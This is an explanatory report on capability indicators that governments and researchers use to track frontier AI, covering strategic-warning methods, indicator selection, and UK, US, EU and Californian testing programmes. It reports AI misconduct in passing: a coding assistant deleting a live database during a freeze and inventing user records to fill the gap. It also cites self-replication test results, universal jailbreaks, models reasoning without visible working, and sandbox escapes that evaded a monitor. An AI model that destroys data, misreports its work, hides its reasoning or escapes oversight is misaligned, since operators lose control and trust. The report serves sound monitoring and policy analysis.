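# Capability indicators for monitoring AI progress in safety and national security forecasting

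## What are capability indicators, and why track AI with them?

A capability indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to show what AI systems can do or will soon be able to do. Governments, AI companies and independent research groups collect indicators such as test scores, amounts of computing power and money, and counts of harmful incidents. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and is meant to anticipate certain dangers. For example, an AI system might help an attacker break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or it might escape its operators' control.

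The word "repeatedly" matters in that definition because it distinguishes monitoring from measurement. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as continuing to measure it so that changes show up. For example, one exam result shows a model's standing on one day, while giving the same exam to every new model over two years shows a rate of progress.

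People often confuse indicators with forecasts and triggers. One indicator is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A particular model's measured time horizon is a reading of that indicator. A forecast is a claim about the future, such as "The best model will handle month-long tasks by the end of next year", and it can turn out wrong even if every measurement behind it was right. A trigger is an indicator value agreed in advance to prompt a review or an action. For example, a ministry might decide to re-examine the defences of the power grid once any model can complete week-long hacking tasks. It can set this trigger without believing any forecast of when that will happen.

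The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sets out five contrasting scenarios for testing policies against. They are built from uncertainties such as how fast AI will improve and whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms will hold it back. None is expected to come true as written, but indicators would allow an official to notice, in 2027 or 2028, which of them the world had begun to resemble.

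The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. At best, capability indicators ease this dilemma by supplying some evidence earlier than it would otherwise arrive.

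### Inputs, capabilities and effects

Indicators fall into three broad kinds, by the stage of an AI system's life that they measure. Inputs are the computing power, money and data that developers use to build the system. The usual example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Capabilities are what the finished model can do, usually measured by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Effects are what happens once people use the model, such as a change in workers' productivity or the number of recorded incidents in which an AI system caused harm.

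A leading indicator changes before the event of concern, which leaves time to act, while a lagging indicator changes afterwards. The same measure can be either, depending on the event. For example, a rising score on hacking tests leads the first serious AI-run attack on a hospital but lags the purchase of the chips used to train the model. Incident counts lag nearly everything a security official would want to prevent, but they are the only one of these measures that records actual harm.

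Whittlestone and Clark suggest that the inputs to AI development may sometimes give earlier warning than test scores or observing systems already in use. Their main example is computing power. They wrote that the amount used to develop a language model is directly related to its potential for later benefit and harm, so a government that knows where large amounts of computing power are going has an early idea of who will soon field a powerful system. They also point to data, noting that companies working on image recognition had moved from training on millions of images to billions.

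Early signals are vague about what a model will be able to do. An order for a hundred thousand chips may come long before the model trained on them, but it gives little idea of whether that model will be better at chemistry or at malware. A hacking test measures a specific ability much more directly, but its results come much later.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Some indicators cover only one part of the process of building a model.

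The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs enormous quantities of text, and often images and sound, through the network. With text, the network predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has had little training in following instructions or completing tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text outside its training data, so a lower loss is better.

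Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. In some cases the rewards reflect the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards for correct answers, which a computer can often check by running the code or comparing the result. Developers then usually add software that lets the model plan, use tools and act on a computer, and often add filters that block dangerous requests.

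Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. A developer could double the effort spent on reinforcement learning and get a far more useful model without changing the base model's loss. A benchmark score, by contrast, is measured at the end and reflects the combined effects of the base model, the reinforcement learning, the tools and the amount of computing the model spends on each answer, so you can't tell from a jump in the score which of them improved.

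The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining. An analyst who tracked only model size through 2025 would probably have underestimated the progress. The balance can shift back, which is a reason to track all of these sources.

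### Strategic warning

Intelligence services were watching for signs of feared events long before anyone applied the habit to AI. They call the work strategic warning. Its purpose, as Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, describe it, is to give policymakers as much time as possible to prepare a response. (Their own subject is the use of AI to anticipate wars and coups, but the purpose is the same when AI is the thing being watched.)

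Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 until 1980, explains the method in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), which she wrote in the early 1970s as a classified handbook for other analysts. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor had shown that a war could begin without a declaration or an obvious prelude. From about 1948, American agencies therefore listed things that the Soviet Union would or might do before starting a war. A list might have a dozen entries for particular steps in calling up an army, rather than a single entry for mobilising manpower.

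Analysts drew the entries from three sources. The first was logic and long precedent, since any attacker has to stock ammunition, move or alert its troops and issue an order. The second was knowledge of the particular country's military doctrine, and the third was what that country had done in a recent crisis. For example, analysts used the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia to refine their lists for the Soviet bloc.

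Grabo distinguishes an indicator, which is a step that analysts expect an adversary might take, from an indication, which is information that the step is under way. For example, "reservists called up" is an indicator, and a report that a certain district has called up its reservists is an indication. People who track AI use "indicator" more loosely, to mean the quantity being tracked, but they also need to separate deciding what to watch from observing a change in it.

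Grabo also separates strategic warning from tactical warning, which is notice to a commander that attacking forces are already on their way. Strategic warning is a judgement that an attack is likely at some point. It can come weeks or months earlier and need not include a date. The lists once sorted their entries into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but most later dropped these categories because leading indicators have no fixed lead time. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, whereas all the preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

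Grabo also did not think that a list could replace an analyst. Even in a major crisis, only a fraction of the listed steps occur, and collectors observe only a fraction of those. In Grabo's view, ticking off entries had never produced a warning and never would; someone has to work out what the evidence means as a whole and then persuade a policymaker. Grabo valued a plain chronology above any other tool, with each item entered under the date it happened rather than the date the report came in. This advice suits AI because a company may have a new capability for months before it publishes a test result.

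*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI almost unchanged. The feared event is that operators can no longer restrain or correct a system. The paper lists seven indicators, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and collects documented cases as indications. In one case from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then filled the gap with more than 4,000 invented user records. The paper summarises the situation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research settings; at level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern; and at level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work. These indicators track how AI systems behave, whereas capability indicators track what they are able to do. A full warning system would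 include both, for much the same reason that Grabo's colleagues studied the Soviet Union's intentions as well as its tanks.

### Where AI differs from a foreign army

Although much of their work is harder, analysts who track AI have one advantage over the Western analysts who assessed Soviet forces. Anyone with access to a model can test it directly, whereas Western analysts could not run a Soviet tank division through exercises.

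The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* lists hidden intentions and capabilities among the intelligence analyst's standing difficulties. The private firms that develop AI conceal selectively, advertising some results and withholding others for commercial or security reasons. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the evidence on how far AI now automates AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

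The technology is also general-purpose. Cold War analysts could write one list for Berlin and another for the Taiwan Strait, because each list concerned one kind of event in one place. A single AI model may write software, summarise biology papers and operate a computer, and the skill that produces working code also helps to produce malware. Progress may also be uneven, with a model excelling at hard problems but failing at simple ones, so no single number describes it. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (Hobbs, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes AI progress along nine separate abilities, from language and creativity to physical manipulation.

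The strongest model may also be unavailable to the public, because companies can use a system internally before releasing it or without ever releasing it. In June 2026, Anthropic described two configurations of a new model that shared the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend important software, while Claude Fable 5 went on general release with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two scored about the same on tests that didn't trigger those safeguards, but on tests that did, Fable 5 scored about as well as a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on hacking could therefore have measured the public product accurately but badly underestimated the underlying model.

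### The case for government monitoring

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early and detailed case that governments should track AI progress themselves. Facial recognition, deepfake video and recommendation algorithms had taken governments by surprise and spread before officials had the tools to deal with them. The underlying technologies had been in research for well over a decade, and officials could have followed them in the open literature. Instead, they convened experts after a problem had arisen, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and too ad hoc. Governments manage the economy with regular inflation figures, and Whittlestone and Clark saw no reason why AI should be harder to track.

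Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments build a standing capacity to measure and monitor AI, covering both systems in use and research progress. They used facial recognition as an example. In 2018, the Gender Shades project showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year, the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were audits at a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing, partly because companies keep updating their products after release.

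They argued that outside contractors could do some of the work, but that government should keep control of the objectives and the core data. That way, policymakers would get answers to their questions, and the state would gain staff who understood the technology. They thought the most likely failure was a measurement office with no connection to the parts of government that make decisions. To avoid this, they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a specific policy need.

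Tracking AI capabilities could help governments check whether deployed systems comply with regulation, publish rankings that reward good products, make impact assessments more rigorous, compare their country's AI sector with others, direct research funding better, and get early warning of risks and opportunities. Of these uses, early warning matters most for national security. For example, an official who noticed a surge of research on AI for attacking computer systems could fund defences before any attacks came.

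Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of oversight. The gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen until some deployment caused a panic and hurried legislation. Private interests would also fund measurement schemes that suited them. CSET's finding about voluntary disclosure suggests that this gap in knowledge exists, at least for automated AI research.

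One part of the proposal is outdated. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, and said they were not seeking privileged access to companies' internal work. Under that rule, a government tester in June 2026 would have had access to Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. Government institutes now test some models before release, by agreement with the developers.

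People disagree about who should see results obtained through privileged access, an issue the 2021 paper hardly had to address. Companies might be more willing to report sensitive figures if they could do so confidentially to an official body. In *Beyond benchmarks*, an article from 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on AI risk, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra acknowledges the appeal of this approach but thinks publication would probably do more good. Researchers are still working out which indicators deserve attention, and interpreting them requires open scientific debate. Cotra argues that a small agency short of technical staff would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly enough, or to convince the public and other policymakers in time if it raised an alarm.

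## How do analysts choose which indicators to track?

Analysts can find candidate indicators by reasoning backwards from a feared outcome to the abilities it would require, or by starting from the questions that divide experts and looking for evidence that would settle them. They can't build a list from past cases, as Grabo's colleagues did after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, because most of the outcomes that people fear from AI have no precedent. Both methods produce more candidates than any office could follow, so analysts need grounds for dropping most of them.

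### Working back from a feared outcome

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, describes one way of reasoning backwards. The analyst picks an event and asks experts which milestones AI research would have to pass before it could happen. The experts then draw the milestones as a graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would help to bring about B. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is a good canary, or early warning sign, because several other abilities may follow quickly once researchers reach it. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with harm from language models and progress towards machines that match people across most tasks.

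Suppose analysts are worried that an AI system will copy itself onto computers its operators don't control. The system would have to obtain its own weights, find a machine powerful enough to run them, install the copy and keep it running unnoticed. All of these steps depend on being able to operate a computer for a long time without help. Being able to pay for a server matters only if the system rents a machine instead of breaking into one. A test of unaided computer use therefore belongs near the top of the list of indicators, even though the skill is harmless in itself and companies sell it as a product.

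The UK government's AI Security Institute applies similar reasoning in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It charts how often models succeed at simplified versions of self-replication and AI research, along with "precursor" skills that the hazardous ones build on. If the precursor skills improve first, testers get some warning.

A capability map is only as accurate as the experts' beliefs about which capabilities depend on which others. AI progress is uneven, so systems may acquire abilities in a different order than people do. If experts draw an arrow between two skills because people need one before the other, a model may reach the forecast outcome by a route that isn't on the map, without triggering the early-warning indicator.

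The US National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, was interested in military surprise and considered a wider range of indicators. Its *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes the forecasting methods of the time as generally incapable of predicting extreme scenarios, so the Council wanted a system that would run continuously and look for signs of disruption. New Space Economy's *Forecasting Disruptive Technologies and Anticipating Disruptive Innovation* (2026), which summarizes this report and its sequel, lists signals, signposts, tipping points, and the enablers and inhibitors of a technology as things such a system would look for. A signpost is an event, named in advance, that would show that the world had started down a particular path.

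Enablers and inhibitors are a useful addition to the canaries method because they don't have to be AI abilities. An analyst worried about AI-designed pathogens might track the price of laboratory robots and the number of DNA suppliers that screen their orders, both of which a graph of AI milestones would probably leave out.

### Starting from disagreements

RAND, an American policy research organisation, chose indicators by whether a change in them would favour one side of a dispute among forecasters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked why people with similar training and the same data expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) at such different dates. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They traced the differences to three disputed questions, which they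 call cruxes: whether bigger versions of today's systems will be enough to reach AGI, how fast capable AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level at key intellectual tasks.

| Domain | What to monitor | What progress would bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests built to resist memorisation | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
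| R&D automation | Share of AI research and engineering tasks largely automated; AI's part in finding new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity effects by workers' skill level; adoption beyond pilot projects; national productivity statistics | How far economic change lags behind capability |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs; whether capability keeps rising at higher spending | Whether extra computing power brings diminishing returns |
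| Sensitive capabilities | Results on tests of hacking, biology and autonomous operation | Whether models have moved from knowing to doing in dangerous fields |

The fluid intelligence and compute rows both concern the dispute over bigger systems. The last row is included because a model that can carry out an attack matters to security officials regardless of who is right about AGI and when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues intend the list for ongoing assessment and warn against treating its entries as automatic tripwires.

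They also recorded where each domain stood in early 2026, and those entries quickly became outdated. Frontier training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. AI had made some workers more productive without visibly affecting national statistics, and models knew a lot about dangerous subjects but had limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. That last judgement no longer held after the jump in hacking ability later that year. The table also places models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles, and FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems. Yet the same document elsewhere gives Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a score of about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 as of 20 February. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics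 has fallen!* (2026). Whether models can reason about unfamiliar problems is still an open question even though the tests chosen to answer it are no longer adequate, which is an argument for keeping the question fixed and expecting to replace the test.

The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the RAND text from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human team reviewed and revised the drafts over many rounds. The team found invented references, outdated facts and blurred concepts, and checked every citation against its source. The RAND text summarises published work and contains no new data, so its tables are best read as judgements about other people's evidence.

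In a second table, RAND rates six signals of how soon AGI might arrive. The ratings measure robustness, meaning how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates rate high. The continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between computing power, data and model performance, rates medium because a new kind of model or training could break them. Predictions of a specific year and forecasts of the effect on output and jobs rate low.

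The high ratings for investment and forecaster surveys look generous. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing most are often those making the boldest claims about AGI, and that some may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind a rival. Investment is therefore a poor independent check on the companies' claims. Forecasters share social circles and incentives, so when several surveys move together, they may partly reflect one shared change of opinion. The rating for computing power is the best justified, although having the chips doesn't guarantee the capability.

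Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI chose indicators for *AI and International Security* (2026) by starting from what officials need to know. They interviewed senior national security figures and listed the technical uncertainties that bear on military force, the resources behind national power, and a state's understanding of its rivals. They then proposed two indicators. "National Inference Compute" would measure the rate at which a country can sustain AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would measure the time between a government's decision to turn computing power to a national purpose and that capacity coming online. A country with many chips scattered among private firms might do well on the first and badly on the second. Both remain proposals, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments seeing computing power as a source of national strength.

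### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is how much more likely a signal is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It is usually the most important criterion and the easiest to neglect, because a signal can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still provide almost no evidence for it.

Take the hypothesis H that within a year some AI system will be able to attack a power grid without expert help. An analyst gives it a probability of 20%. The signal S is that a model passes a certain hacking test, and the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing this if H is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once the signal has appeared:

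P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

The result depends heavily on how often models would pass the test even if H were false. If that chance is 40%, the calculation is

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

If the chance is only 5%, it becomes

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

Both tests catch a true threat equally often. Out of 100 such situations, H would be true in 20, and each test would give the signal in 16 of those. The easier test would also produce 32 false alarms, compared with four for the harder one. If no model passes, the probability of H falls from 20% to about 8% with the easier test and 5% with the harder one.

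The ratio between the two chances is 2 for the easier test (80% against 40%) and 16 for the harder one (80% against 5%). Ratios multiply when signals are independent, so four independent signals with a ratio of 2 would provide as much evidence as one with a ratio of 16. But AI benchmarks are seldom independent. Pruet and colleagues note that large improvements in mathematics, coding and writing tend to come at the same time. An analyst who counts gains on four such tests as four independent pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

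Some popular indicators do little to distinguish between competing views of AI progress. Both sides of the dispute over bigger systems expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another rise is little help in choosing between them. Sarma and colleagues would instead track training runs costing $10 billion or more, and whether the resulting models can handle genuinely new kinds of task. National productivity figures have a similar weakness. If they show no effect from AI, that fits the view that companies will be slow to absorb it, but also the early years of a technology such as electricity, which took decades to raise measured productivity.

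Analysts have to estimate the 40% and the 5%, because there are too few past cases to measure them for a real AI threat. The estimates are still useful, because two colleagues who agree that a test result is "worrying" may discover that one thinks a harmless model would pass the test half the time and the other thinks it would almost never pass.

### Lead time, gaming, cost and comparability

Analysts need to compare an indicator's lead time with the time a response takes. In 1994, for example, Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a sufficiently powerful quantum computer break widely used encryption. NIST announced a competition for replacement methods about twenty years later, and organisations then needed many more years to adopt them. An indicator that gave only a year's notice of such a computer would have come much too late. Long intervals between readings also reduce lead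 time, and Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if the most consequential capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

Companies can game any indicator that brings prestige or money. In 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model it released to the public. Scores can also be inflated unintentionally, through contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options in questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. A company can tune a model for a leaderboard in weeks, but physical inputs such as data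 centres are harder to fake.

Indicators vary widely in how much they cost to track. Anyone can copy published scores into a spreadsheet, whereas a private test needs experts to write the questions and security to keep them out of training data. Some of the most valuable information is hard to get because only the developers hold it. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, but a company that reports it when others don't may help its competitors or invite regulation. CSET found that the first laws requiring transparency from frontier developers did not focus on this indicator.

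Indicators that are hard to game are often hard to compare over time. New questions every month make a test hard to train for, but a higher score in June than in May might only mean that June's questions were easier. Keeping the same questions avoids this problem until the models have learned them or the test reaches saturation, meaning that scores are so high that the test no longer separates the models.

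A saturated benchmark may still contain useful questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined biology tests task by task, using a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a harder group still did, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An office that dropped a whole benchmark because its average had flattened would have stopped tracking the tasks that still showed progress.

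### What a chosen set can miss

An indicator can meet all these criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Most of the best-known indicators track the race to build the most capable model, but China's developers also compete in other areas. Chan's testimony to the US Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), described Chinese efforts centred on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributed this focus partly to government policy and partly to necessity, because US export controls and a shortage of capital limit the computing power available to Chinese firms.

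China trails the United States on the usual indicators. Chan put its best models several months or more behind the American frontier, and contrasted Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the performance gap between the two countries' top models has almost closed. Both accounts can be right, because a lag of a few months can mean a difference of only a few points on a nearly saturated test.

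China looks stronger on other measures. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and developers there have built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. The Chinese firm Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing doesn't assume the country with the most powerful model will be the dominant AI power.

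These figures also have weaknesses. People may download a model without using it, and some of the efficiency comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported large distillation campaigns, although Chan doubts that these explain more than part of China's progress.

The choice of indicator depends on which outcome an analyst is worried about. An analyst concerned about loss of control has good reason to track the most capable system anywhere, while one concerned about economic dependence needs download counts. An analyst concerned about misuse by criminals or terrorists needs to know when a dangerous ability reaches a model that anyone can download and modify. American government testers have found that it is easier to bypass the safety rules of Chinese models through prompting than those of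 American ones. An office that follows only the top score will record a new hacking ability when it first appears in a closely guarded product, but may have no way to notice when the same ability reaches a freely available model.

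## What do governments measure, and how do they get the data?

The two main government programmes for testing frontier models, in the United Kingdom and the United States, depend on the developers' consent. A company lets government testers use a model, sometimes before its release, and the testers set it tasks. The European Union and California require developers by law to hand over certain information. Other bodies, such as the OECD, assess AI from published evidence and do no testing of their own.

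### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science department, has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had examined more than 30 by the end of 2025. Developers give it access through an API, which lets testers send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. They sometimes give access before release, or with different safeguards from those on the public version. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's model with its cybersecurity filters switched off, to see what the model would attempt without them.

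The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report covers six domains: hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. To test knowledge of biology, the institute asks models more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience score about 38%. To test practical help, it has models write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. An automated judge marks these from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. The institute tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check the marks. In a study with human volunteers, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

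The institute measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to get past them. Testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. They have found one in every system they have tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological weapons and similar misuse from one model, but more than seven hours with a model released six months later.

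The loss-of-control tests include 11 simplified self-replication tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. An average score would have hidden that the later steps still limited the models.

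For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It began publishing trends because progress was fast enough to affect many parts of people's lives, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report also aims to cut through hype and misinformation. The first edition, from December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025 and doesn't name them. The institute promised regular editions, but during 2026 it also published many findings separately, some of them about named models. One of these findings, on the spread of dangerous abilities to models that anyone can download, was that two recent Chinese open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

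In December 2026, the institute reported on how easily a model can be caught doing something wrong. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Seven months earlier, the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had drawn on interviews with 25 experts to describe how this might happen.

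The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also describes an experiment in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

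The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs there. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. The institute tested a pre-release version without safeguards and told it to escape, so the experiment measured what a model could do and provides little evidence of how often a deployed model would try.

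### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first testing agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements, and that CAISI had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. The agreements provide for testing before release. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that specialists from other departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, take part through a task force.

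CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. It has published comparisons of Chinese and American models and reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Amrith Ramkumar, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited in Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The story relied on several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some people in the administration reportedly objected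 that a new group was about to duplicate CAISI's work.

That new work came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

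In effect, outsiders can't see the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the White House had finalised the tests by early August, but an official didn't say which metrics they would use or how the government would report the results. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration still hadn't released the framework.

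NIST has continued to build its own tests. In July it announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

Company leaders added a set of voluntary promises on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Ruiz describes the accord as a safety pledge in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"*.

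The Trump administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", and officials have promoted the name even in unrelated briefings (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). CAISI seems to have changed its name too. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners.

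### Other programmes

| Programme | What it covers | Where the data come from | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Nine human abilities, on scales from level 1 to level 5 | Experts' judgement of published evidence | The public, since June 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Published research | The public, in a full edition about once a year |
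| EU AI Act | General-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm | Developers' tests and incident reports; the EU's AI Office can also demand documents and run tests | Mainly the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Developers' safety plans, incident reports and risk assessments | The public for some documents; the state's emergency services office for others |
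| China's registration of generative AI services | Mainly forbidden content | Developers' tests and filings | The internet regulator |

The OECD's scales compare AI with people, which makes them easier for a minister to understand than a benchmark score. But a system can improve a great deal without reaching the next level, so the scales give poor early warning. The international report is also more useful as an overview than as an early warning. It makes no policy recommendations, and its second edition drew on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the law firm Trowers.

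The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the Union. This trigger depends on the experts' judgement and has no fixed numerical threshold. After an alert, the office can request information from the developer and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself. The Act also uses training compute as one factor in deciding which models carry the heaviest duties.

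California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few legal requirements through which any American government learns about unreleased models, but the companies do the assessments themselves and the summaries are confidential.

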